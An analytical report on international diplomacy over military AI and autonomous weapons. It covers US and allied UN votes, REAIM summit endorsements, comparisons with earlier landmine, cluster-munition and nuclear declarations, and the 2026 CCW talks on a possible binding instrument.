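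At the same meeting, the United States joined the consensus on a permanent UN mechanism for cyber security, which the secretariat expected to require about $980,000 in extra resources in 2026. The talks on military AI would have required $77,600. The American objection was therefore to UN involvement in AI in particular, not to new UN processes in general. Klare links this objection to Trump's aim of "global dominance" in the technology and to the AI industry's claim that even mild international controls would hold it back.

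The stated reasons do not explain the refusal in A Coruña, because the delegate had welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN, which is where the REAIM summits take place. The United States had not opposed the summits in November either. Russia complained that two paragraphs of the resolution promoted them, but no state voted against either paragraph, according to Reaching Critical Will's tallies. Three months later the United States declined to endorse the summit's text, and Reuters' report from the summit gives no American explanation. Either the United States had extended its objection to any multilateral text on military AI, or its objection had always been broader than the delegate said.

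The status of the Political Declaration is unclear, because a political promise can lapse without any government cancelling it. The United States does not seem to have announced a withdrawal from the declaration, or any new work under it, since Trump took office. The delegate described the United States as the "gold standard" for military AI and cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, but did not mention the declaration, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by then.

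Most of the declaration's first supporters have since endorsed the Pathways to Action, although the United States, which sponsored the declaration, has not. Of the 44 UN members that had joined the United States by late November 2023, 34 (77 per cent) are on the list of endorsers that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

### Allies in the General Assembly

A difference-in-differences comparison estimates the effect of an event by measuring the change in a group that the event should affect, then subtracting the change over the same period in a group that it should not affect. The subtraction removes whatever influenced both groups. Here the event is the American switch on autonomous weapons between the Assembly votes of 2024 and 2025, and the group it should affect is NATO.

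| Group | Voted no or abstained, 2024 | Voted no or abstained, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 NATO members other than the United States | 6 (19%) | 2 (6%) | −13 points |
| 161 UN members outside NATO | 12 (7%) | 10 (6%) | −1 point |

When the United States changed its position, the share of allies withholding support fell by about 12 points more than the share of other states. It should have risen relative to other states if allies followed Washington. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania switched from abstaining to voting yes when the United States switched from yes to no. Poland and Türkiye, the two allies that abstained in 2025, had also abstained in 2024.

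The resolution's text also changed between 2024 and 2025, which makes this result harder to interpret. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, which some eastern allies saw as a rival to the Geneva talks. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to finish their own work, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) stresses. This made the text easier for those allies to accept and could have hidden a smaller pull towards the American position.

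The military AI resolution is a better test because its sponsors made it slightly more ambitious in 2025 by adding the talks in Geneva. The United States changed its vote from yes to no. According to the United Nations, only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no in the Assembly. None of the 31 NATO allies voted no or abstained, and neither did Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea or Thailand, which have their own defence treaties with Washington.

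Allies did not vote with the United States even when they shared its objection. In the same committee session, France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States on a resolution about environmental standards in arms control, saying they saw no direct connection between the two subjects. The United States then cast the only vote against the resolution, which passed 170 to 1 with two abstentions.

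The same thing happened a year later on a text unrelated to AI. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted on a resolution about the illicit trade in small arms, which Japan, Colombia and South Africa had drafted. Members had adopted it by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025. This time it passed by 178 to 1 with no abstentions, and the United States cast the only no vote, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a Japanese news report. One of the resolution's sponsors was an American ally.

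These votes test whether allies follow Washington without being asked, since there is no sign in the record that American diplomats pressed allied governments to vote no. A request might have changed some votes. The allies also have not turned against American positions on AI in general. When the Second Committee voted on Russia's draft about civilian AI in November 2026, the United States and the European Union both objected to it, EconoTimes reported.

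### Argentina and Israel

At first glance, Argentina seems to have followed the United States. It voted for the first autonomous weapons resolution in 2023 but abstained in 2024 and 2025. It also abstained on military AI in 2025 and voted with the United States against the text on AI in nuclear command. It is missing from Spain's list as well.

The United Nations' account of the Assembly's votes in December 2025 lists every state that voted no on each of seven texts the United States opposed. These lists give a rough measure of how closely Argentina and Israel voted with the United States.

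| Text the United States opposed, December 2025 | Argentina | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | No | No |
| Military AI | Abstained | No |
| Autonomous weapons | Abstained | No |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East | No | No |
| Risk of nuclear proliferation in the Middle East | No | No |
| Arms race in outer space | Neither no nor abstained | No |
| Confidence-building measures in outer space | Abstained | No |

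Argentina voted no with the United States on three of the seven texts and abstained on the two resolutions most relevant to this subject. The seven are not a random sample, because the United Nations names dissenters mainly when there are few of them, but they are the votes on which the United States most needed support.

The timing also counts against the idea that Argentina followed Washington. Argentina abstained in the vote on autonomous weapons in December 2024, when the Biden administration was still voting yes. Trump had won the election four weeks earlier, so Buenos Aires may have been anticipating his policy. But Javier Milei had already been president for a year and had his own disputes with the UN, including over its development goals, to which the American delegate also objected in 2025. The two governments seem to have reached similar positions separately, because both countries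 had elected similar leaders.

Israel abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024 and voted no in 2025, moving in the same year and the same direction as the United States. American protection may have made that easier, but Israel also objected to wording that hinted at a legal framework, which would have been a reason to vote no whatever the United States did.

### Allies and the A Coruña text

American influence is more likely to show in endorsements than in UN votes, because a government can decline to endorse without having to explain itself. Seven NATO members besides the United States are missing from Spain's list of endorsers: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia.

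It is uncertain whether these seven endorsed the Seoul text. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reports about 60 endorsers, but that total doesn't show whether the seven were among them. All seven had joined the American declaration by the end of 2023. If they also endorsed the Seoul text, they left the REAIM process when Washington did. If not, they had only ever supported the American text, and their absence in 2026 was not a change of position. The first case would support the alliance view much more strongly than the second.

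The totals still limit how much of the decline came from NATO. The Seoul document had 61 endorsers, of which at most 32 can have been NATO members, so at least 29 came from outside the alliance. Spain's list has only 21 endorsers from outside it. Support therefore fell by at least 28 per cent outside NATO and by at most 25 per cent inside it, even with the United States included. Brunei, which is not a NATO member, endorsed in Seoul but is missing in 2026. If the decline had come mainly from American allies in NATO, support would have fallen more inside the alliance than outside it.

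The most direct evidence that American policy affected other governments comes from delegates at the A Coruña summit. More than one told Reuters that some countries were hesitant because of the current transatlantic tension and uncertainty about relations in the coming months and years. Reuters named neither the delegates nor the hesitant countries.

The seven missing allies did not oppose the UN's military AI resolution in December 2025, although the United States voted against it. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that European governments spent the weeks before the February summit worrying that the United States might annex Greenland. Governments that depended on American protection may have been less willing to contradict Washington in February than in December.

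But the strain did not deter the states most exposed to it. Denmark, whose kingdom includes Greenland, endorsed the Pathways, as did Canada, Iceland and Norway. So did Finland, which has a longer border with Russia than any of the allies that did not endorse. Hesitation about Washington cannot have been a general European reaction, though it may account for some of the seven absences.

### Other reasons for a shorter list

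The list may be shorter because the text was more concrete than some states liked, as the UN researcher Yasmin Afina told Reuters. That explanation doesn't fit the missing NATO allies well, because they had already endorsed the American declaration. That declaration also contains concrete measures and includes a promise to implement them, while the Pathways only "invite" states to act.

The text was also milder than it might have been. RSIS compares it with the final report of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group that published five core recommendations in September 2025. The Pathways reflect two of them but leave out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. They also drop the Seoul document's clause on nuclear weapons, which the United States had accepted in 2024, so on that subject, at least, the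 2026 text was less demanding than the one Washington had signed.

Some governments may just be late to endorse. The list grew from 35 states at the close of the summit on 5 February to 40 when RSIS wrote three weeks later, and then to 45. Poland joined the American declaration only at the end of 2023, ten months after its launch, so its absence from a newer list may not be a refusal. But the list would still need 16 more states to match Seoul's.

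A different host and lower attendance explain part of the fall. Seoul drew 96 states and A Coruña 85. If 64 per cent of the states in A Coruña had endorsed, as in Seoul, there would have been about 54 endorsements. Assuming that all the late endorsers attended, lower attendance therefore accounts for about seven of the 16 missing endorsements, and attendees' lower willingness to sign accounts for the other nine. Unfamiliarity with the host is unlikely to have kept Poland, Slovakia and the Baltic states away, since they work with Spain every week in the EU and NATO.

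Summit fatigue is harder to measure. The organisers had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum during the delay. Some observers blame the UN resolutions for diverting attention. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both processes. This is only partly convincing, since a small foreign ministry might feel that voting for a UN resolution was enough, whoever sponsored it.

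Governments may have tired of the summits, but they remained interested in military AI. The military AI resolution kept the support of more than 160 states in 2025. On 15–17 June 2026, despite the American no vote, UN members held the talks that the resolution had created, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first UN gathering on military AI.

### How the four views did

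Each of the four views implies something about what the United States and its allies should have done.

| View | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Allies move towards the American position in the UN and stay off the 2026 list | No ally joined the American votes on autonomous weapons or military AI; 24 of 31 NATO allies endorsed the Pathways |
| Military capability | Neither the United States nor its allies change much, because their forces did not | Right about the allies, wrong about the United States |
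| Regime type and humanitarian commitments | Allies stay put; American support weakens if its democratic institutions do | Right about the allies; right about the direction of the American change |
| Endorsements reveal little | Governments reverse themselves easily and pay no visible price | Right about the United States and Argentina; does not explain why the allies were so steady |

The alliance view fit the evidence worst. A weaker version, that a few exposed states avoid contradicting Washington when relations are bad, is still possible, but it applies to at most seven governments and may apply to none.

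The regime-type view appeared to predict best, but the American case is weak evidence for it because one election could have caused both the lower American democracy score and the new votes. The allies' steady behaviour cannot distinguish this view from the capability view, since regime type and capability both change slowly and the two views made the same prediction.

No NATO government abstained on the military AI resolution, although many European governments were anxious to keep the United States as an ally. If votes had no consequences, abstaining would have been an easy way to please it. Perhaps EU members were keeping to a common line, or perhaps an abstention would have hurt their standing in the EU more than it helped them with the United States. Either way, these governments' votes mattered more than the sceptics suppose.

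Who had won the last election is the factor that best fits the two clearest reversals, but none of the four views includes it. Argentina changed its vote after Milei took office, and the United States did so after Trump took office. Alliances and weapons programmes did not change nearly as fast as the government in either country.

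## Whether endorsers of non-binding texts go on to accept binding ones

Argentina helped propose binding rules on autonomous weapons, then opposed negotiating them after a change of president. A government that has only endorsed a declaration has promised much less than Argentina had, so its endorsement may be a poor guide to whether it would join a treaty. One test is to count how many endorsers already want a binding instrument. Another is to see whether governments that endorsed earlier declarations on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and explosive weapons later accepted binding rules.

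### Treaty supporters, treaty opponents and endorsers

The standard count of treaty supporters comes from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. *The Political Landscape* counted 129 of 195 states in favour of a binding instrument in April 2025, with 12 against and 54 undecided. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number in favour at 130 by September 2026.

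That count is generous, because it includes any state that has expressed general support since monitoring began. Stop Killer Robots' headline from the November 2026 CCW review conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, gives a lower figure. Support is also lower among the 26 countries that spoke most at the Geneva group's March 2026 session. Automated Decision Research counts 13 that want a legal instrument, eight that do not and five that have not declared a position.

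*The Political Landscape* names the 12 opponents of a treaty: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of them (Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) endorsed the Pathways to Action. The same four, along with Estonia and India, voted yes in committee on the 2025 autonomous weapons resolution, so a yes vote was a poor sign of support for a treaty. Australia, Estonia and the United Kingdom also voted for the paragraph that looked ahead to negotiations. All five states that voted no in committee are among the 12, so a no vote was a reliable sign of opposition.

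Most treaty supporters did not endorse the Pathways. Of the 45 endorsers, four oppose a treaty, and *The Political Landscape* describes a fifth, Canada, as undeclared. Even if the other 40 all support a treaty, 89 of the 129 states in favour of one (69 per cent) are missing from the Spanish foreign ministry's list of endorsers. The absent states include Brazil, Egypt, Fiji, Mexico, New Zealand, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka.

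An older list from Human Rights Watch allows an exact comparison. It names 30 states that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2020, 28 of them UN members. The next table compares these 28 states, the 12 opponents and the members of three regional groups with all other UN members.

| Group | In the group: endorsed the Pathways | In the group: did not | Other UN members: endorsed | Other UN members: did not |
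|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called for a ban by 2020 | 7 (25%) | 21 | 38 (23%) | 127 |
| Opposed a treaty in April 2025 | 4 (33%) | 8 | 41 (23%) | 140 |
| Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa | 5 (11%) | 40 | 40 (27%) | 108 |

States that had called for a ban were no more likely to endorse than other states. Treaty opponents were slightly more likely to, but one fewer endorsement among the 12 would nearly erase that difference. Seven early supporters of a ban endorsed: Austria, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Morocco, Pakistan and Panama. Calling for a ban was not a firm commitment. Argentina, China and Nicaragua were on the 2020 list of states calling for one, but all three abstained on the 2025 resolution, though China had wanted to ban only the use of the weapons.

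The third row covers regions whose governments have jointly called for a treaty. More than 30 countries met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 and adopted a communiqué urging states to negotiate a binding instrument. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration that September calling for the "urgent pursuit" of one, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024), an American organisation that campaigns on AI risks. West African governments did the same in Freetown in April 2024.

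Only five of these 45 governments endorsed the Pathways (Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Panama and Senegal), and none of the five belongs to CARICOM. Distance and small foreign ministries probably explain much of this, but some treaty supporters may also distrust declarations, fearing that one will take the place of a treaty. At the CCW's 2021 review conference, South Africa cautioned against an instrument "of a political nature only".

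### The 2025 call for negotiations

In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement in Geneva on behalf of 42 states, 39 CCW members and three observers. The states said that the draft elements under discussion were a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (Brazil and others, *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others.

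The statement went further than a yes vote in New York, because it called on other governments to start negotiating rules. But it asked for less than a ban, and it referred only to "an instrument", without the word "binding". Automated Decision Research notes that some states backing negotiations have never explicitly supported a legal instrument. France is a likely example. Stop Killer Robots (2020) listed it among eight firm opponents of a treaty, and in 2023 France said it was ready to negotiate measures without defining the final instrument. The draft also contains no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which campaigners consider essential.

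Of the 42 states, 41 are UN members (the other is Palestine), and 21 of those later endorsed the Pathways:

- Joined the call and endorsed the Pathways (21): Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Chile, Denmark, Ecuador, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Norway, Pakistan, Panama, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.
- Joined the call only (20): Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Lesotho, Malawi, Mexico, Montenegro, Nauru, New Zealand, North Macedonia, Peru, Samoa, Sierra Leone, Thailand and Uruguay.
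- Endorsed the Pathways only (24): among them Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
- Did neither: 128 UN members.

Among endorsers, 47 per cent had joined the call, compared with 14 per cent of other UN members. This suggests that endorsers are more willing to negotiate, but the comparison has two weaknesses. About a third of UN members are not CCW members, so many of the 128 non-endorsers could not take part as members, though observers could associate themselves with the statement. The call also came before the Pathways, so the comparison can't show that endorsing them led states to support negotiations.

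The American-led Political Declaration is a better test, since the State Department published its list of endorsers almost two years before the call. The next table shows how many states in each group joined the call, excluding the United States, which did not join.

| Group | Had endorsed the Political Declaration by November 2023 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| EU and NATO members | 17 of 33 (52%) | 1 of 2 |
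| Other UN members | 1 of 11 (9%) | 22 of 146 (15%) |
| All | 18 of 44 (41%) | 23 of 148 (16%) |

Overall, endorsers were more than twice as likely as other states to join the call. Outside the EU and NATO, however, only one of the 11 endorsers (Malawi) joined, a slightly lower rate than among non-endorsers. Inside the two organisations, almost every state had endorsed, leaving few non-endorsers for comparison. The link between endorsing a declaration and wanting to negotiate therefore exists largely because European states tended to do both.

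Montenegro and North Macedonia did not endorse the Pathways, but both joined the call for negotiations on autonomous weapons, so their absence from Spain's list can hardly mean that they reject new rules. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, says that 14 NATO states joined the call, but its own list contains 16.

The United Kingdom was not one of them, although it often calls the CCW its preferred forum. Article 36 calls joining such a statement "a very low level of ask" and attributes the refusal to anxious officials. Two months later the British government voted for the UN paragraph that referred to future negotiations, and three months after that it endorsed the Pathways. It was willing to support principles and the prospect of negotiations without calling for them to begin.

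The Netherlands was also missing, probably because a Dutch diplomat chaired the Geneva group and a chair is expected to stay neutral. Hungary joined in November 2025 with Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria, when Brazil and others (2025) submitted the statement as a working paper. That brought the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). Another 26 states joined in March 2026, many through a statement by the African Group, and four more joined in the final session.

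The total of 76 includes 70 CCW members, a majority of the convention's parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). These states had backed earlier versions of the text. Russia and the United States then had several provisions cut, including references to design and development, so it is uncertain whether all 76 would back the final version.

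### Four earlier declarations

Governments have announced positions on weapons before any treaty existed several times. Four cases since 1996 show how many of those governments later accepted a binding treaty.

Canada held a conference on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa in October 1996. Only governments that accepted the draft declaration could take part in full, and the rest came as observers. Fifty states endorsed the declaration, which called for a legally binding ban as soon as possible. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a treaty in December 1997, and 122 states did.

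More than nine in ten of the 50 states that endorsed the 1996 Ottawa Declaration on landmines eventually joined the Mine Ban Treaty, though some took years. Greece and Türkiye became members in 2003, and Finland and Poland in 2012. The United States, which had endorsed the declaration, wanted an exception for its mines in Korea and stayed out when it did not get one. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea stayed out too. Endorsing the declaration was not a strong predictor of joining the treaty, because about eight in ten of the states that had not endorsed it also joined.

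Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, after states at the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban. At Oslo in February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments present committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Japan, Poland and Romania declined. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and 38 of the 46 endorsers (83 per cent) have since joined it, compared with about half of all other states.

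Of the eight endorsers that did not join the treaty, Angola and Indonesia signed without ratifying, and Argentina, Egypt, Finland, Jordan, Latvia and Serbia never signed. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, none of which had endorsed the Oslo Declaration, did not join either. But France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave up stockpiles to join, and so did Japan, which had refused to endorse the declaration.

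A much smaller share of the Humanitarian Pledge's endorsers went on to accept a binding text. Austria launched the pledge in December 2014 at a conference on the effects of nuclear weapons, and 127 states endorsed its promise to "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting them. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a project that tracks the treaty. By late 2025 the treaty had 74 members, so at most 74 of the 127 endorsers, or 58 per cent, had become full members.

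No nuclear-armed state or NATO member endorsed the pledge or joined the treaty. Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Sweden and Switzerland voted to adopt the treaty but have not signed it. Such cases are common enough that the Monitor's *State profiles* has a category of "other supporters" for states that favour the treaty but have not signed it.

Four years after the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, governments hold conferences on putting it into practice but have not begun negotiating a treaty, so its endorsers have had no binding text to accept. The 83 early endorsers included the United States, which had resisted the draft. According to the country profile *United States*, American diplomats said that it was generally not feasible in combat to restrict or refrain from using such weapons in populated areas, and warned that a provision requiring this could keep the United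 States from joining. China, India, Israel and Russia did not endorse the declaration.

| Declaration | Early endorsers | Share that joined the treaty | Military powers outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, 1996 | 50 | More than 90% | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, United States |
| Oslo, 2007 | 46 | 83% | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, United States |
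| Humanitarian Pledge, 2014 | 127 | At most 58% by late 2025 | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Explosive weapons, 2022 | 83 | No treaty | Not applicable |

Four cases are too few to support a rule, and people remember the campaigns that succeeded. Still, the differences between the cases make sense. Mines and cluster munitions were useful to armies but not central to most countries' defence. Nuclear weapons are central to the defence of the states that have them and of their allies, and few of the governments that joined the nuclear ban had ever relied on them. Several governments, particularly those that border Russia, now seem to see autonomous weapons as closer to nuclear weapons in their importance to defence.

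Some endorsers have also left the binding treaties they joined. Finland and Poland, both among the 50 states that endorsed the Ottawa Declaration, gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty, and Lithuania, which endorsed the Oslo Declaration, left the cluster munitions convention that March. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that the convention's other members met in Laos in autumn 2026. Campaigners maintain that such treaties create lasting norms. JRS's *Joint civil society statement on humanitarian disarmament* (2025), which a Harvard lawyer delivered to the First Committee, says the approach can "weather geopolitical tempests", while acknowledging attacks on several fronts. The withdrawals are a problem for that view, since these states left when the threat from Russia grew.

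### Whether treaties screen or constrain

If many endorsers go on to join binding agreements, the declarations may have led them to accept rules they would otherwise have refused, or the governments that endorsed may have had little to give up. The same problem arises in the study of treaties, where political scientists have argued over whether a treaty constrains its members (changes what they do) or screens them (attracts states that would have behaved that way anyway).

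The debate began over a monetary commitment. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its founding agreement, under which they promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that governments which had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions than those which had not, and concluded that the legal commitment affected their behaviour.

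Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the two groups had differed from the start. The Fund encouraged governments to accept the article only once they had removed their restrictions and were unlikely to need them again. When she estimated the decision to accept and the later behaviour together, to allow for unmeasured influences on both, most of the apparent effect disappeared.

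The disagreement comes down to one number that nobody can observe. Let:

- a be the share of treaty members that avoid a practice
- b be the share of those members that would have avoided it without the treaty
- c be the share of non-members that avoid it

The gap that an observer sees is a − c, which splits into two parts:

a − c = (a − b) + (b − c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of a treaty's members avoid a weapon (a), 75 per cent of them would have avoided it without the treaty (b), and 40 per cent of non-members avoid it (c). Of the 50-point gap between members and non-members, 15 points are the treaty's constraining effect (a − b) and 35 are the screening effect (b − c).

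Researchers therefore have to estimate b. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins did so by matching governments that had accepted Article VIII with governments in similar circumstances that had not. They found that acceptance still made restrictions less likely. Matching works only if researchers have measured every relevant influence, while von Stein's method relies on assumptions about unmeasured ones. Neither side has clearly won, and both effects probably operate in most treaties.

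The weapons treaties provide evidence of both screening and constraint. Many members of the landmine treaty had never produced mines, so their membership is almost entirely screening. Britain's experience with cluster munitions looks more like constraint. The government endorsed the Oslo Declaration intending to keep two types that it considered acceptable, gave them up in the last days of the Dublin negotiations, and destroyed more than 38 million bomblets over the next five years. The recent withdrawals can be read either way. If the withdrawing governments had thought the treaties meant nothing, they could have stayed in and ignored them, so the obligation must have mattered to them, but it did not keep them in once they wanted the weapons badly enough.

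For military AI, screening would make it easier to predict which governments would join a treaty, but their joining would be less valuable because they would change little. If a treaty on autonomous weapons did constrain its members, endorsers with programmes to protect would have good reason not to join. Four of the 45 endorsers of the Pathways already say they don't want a treaty, and three of those four, Australia, Japan and South Korea, are building up their forces against a well-armed neighbour or rival.

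### How the REAIM texts differ

The Ottawa and Oslo declarations separated governments that wanted a treaty from those that did not, because they announced a treaty as the goal. A government that did not want one had to refuse, as Japan, Poland and Romania did in Oslo, or endorse something it opposed. The REAIM documents contain no such commitment, so South Korea and the United Kingdom could endorse the Pathways without contradicting their opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons. The 83 per cent from Oslo is therefore a poor basis for predicting how many REAIM endorsers would join such a treaty.

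The earlier campaigns also had features the present talks lack. Human Rights Watch (2022) blames the CCW's slow progress on lack of a common purpose, reliance on consensus, absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. In Oslo, the endorsing states had agreed on a purpose and a deadline before bargaining began, and no opponent could block them.

The 2025 call for negotiations is closer to the Oslo Declaration than any summit text is, although the call sets no deadline and leaves open the legal form of the result. The REAIM texts most resemble the explosive weapons declaration, which states negotiated as a political commitment from the start. The United States and most of NATO endorsed that declaration, and nobody has proposed a date for turning it into law.

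Still, many REAIM endorsers have endorsed a declaration before and then joined the treaty that followed. Of the 45 states on Spain's list, 24 had endorsed the Oslo Declaration, and all of those except Finland joined the cluster munitions convention. In September 2025, 17 of these 24 (71 per cent) joined the call to negotiate on autonomous weapons, compared with four of the other 21 endorsers (19 per cent): Bulgaria, Ecuador, Pakistan and Panama. Most of the 24 are in the EU, so common EU positions may account for part of the difference.

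All 45 governments on Spain's list are endorsers, so endorsement doesn't distinguish those that want to negotiate a treaty from those that don't. Whether a government endorsed the Oslo Declaration in 2007 is a far better predictor. Of the four declared treaty opponents among them, only the United Kingdom did so.

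## What the patterns imply for negotiating binding rules

Norway started the Oslo process after CCW members failed in 2006 to agree on negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. In November 2026 CCW members failed to agree on negotiating rules for autonomous weapons, so treaty supporters again have to decide whether to keep trying there or negotiate elsewhere. The record of endorsements and votes gives some idea of which governments would join talks outside the CCW.

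### The Geneva talks of 2026

The CCW's expert group finished its three-year mandate on 5 September with a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it, which is the convention's whole membership. Under consensus, every member that does not object counts as agreeing, so the number does not show how many governments favored the text.

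The November review conference had to decide what the expert group would do next. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable. The United States wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat.

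| Mandate | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States, as reported | Five years | Non-binding agreement |
| Final decision, 21 November | Until 2028 | "An instrument" whose legal force is undecided |

Before the conference met, the First Committee approved a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote on 29 October was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, as they had in committee a year earlier on a text that only anticipated negotiations. About 92 per cent of participating states voted yes in both years,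 so the firmer wording lost the sponsors almost no support. It helped them little in Geneva, where four of the five opponents are CCW members and any one of them could block a decision.

The conference began badly. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day over the European Union's right to speak as an observer, a dispute that Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) also describes. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that members never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the mandate then weakened:

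1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening the main wording was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing humanitarian law.
4. Overnight, treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
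5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said "negotiate" and still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.
6. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Rauf also reports the last two changes and attributes the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russia. 日本時事新聞 adds that members left the question of legal force to the expert group's recommendation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

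Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia as the state that blocked negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. Both can be right, because one objection is enough to prevent consensus. Once Russia had refused the word "negotiate", the United States, Israel and India did not have to reveal whether they would have refused it too. The American vote in October and the reported five-year proposal suggest that the United States would have.

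### Consensus in the CCW

The simplest option is to use the new mandate. All ten leading developers compared earlier are CCW members, and neither Russia nor the United States will have rejected any text that emerges in 2028. The voting record suggests such a text would state that existing law applies, encourage legal reviews and call for human responsibility. Almost every member could accept it. It would resemble the Pathways to Action, perhaps with a few provisions in legal form.

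The United Kingdom and the 14 states that joined its 2025 statement make the strongest case for negotiating a protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Most autonomous weapons would escape a protocol that the governments building them did not join, and those governments take part in the convention's talks in Geneva. The convention has also produced a strict rule before. Its 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and China, Russia and the United States all joined it. That precedent is weaker for autonomous weapons because no army depended on blinding lasers, while Russia and Ukraine use increasingly autonomous drones every day.

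Campaigners respond that the same two governments can say no again under this mandate. Løvold reports that before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had called any mandate without a specified outcome a "meaningless waste of resources". CCW members last adopted a protocol in 2003.

Timing is another obstacle to this route. Changes of government explain the clearest reversals in the voting record, but the mandate ends in 2028 and the current American presidential term ends in January 2029, so the American delegates will answer to the same administration throughout the talks. Russia has consistently been opposed. A binding protocol by 2028 would therefore need both governments to change course without any of the events that have changed votes before.

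### A majority vote in the General Assembly

The Assembly could call a treaty conference in which a two-thirds majority adopts the text, and supporters would have enough votes. Abstentions don't count, so opponents would need more than half as many votes as supporters to block it. At the November conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, and it would take at least 50 noes to defeat them. If all 12 declared treaty opponents voted no, along with all 15 states that insisted in 2025 on keeping negotiations in the CCW, there would be 21 noes, because six states are in both groups.

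In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Within a week its sponsors took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. India and Russia also abstained and have stayed out. The United States signed but never ratified. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also take the expert group's September text to the General Assembly. But delegates weakened that text to satisfy Russia and the United States, so the sponsors would have to strengthen it first or accept the weaker version.

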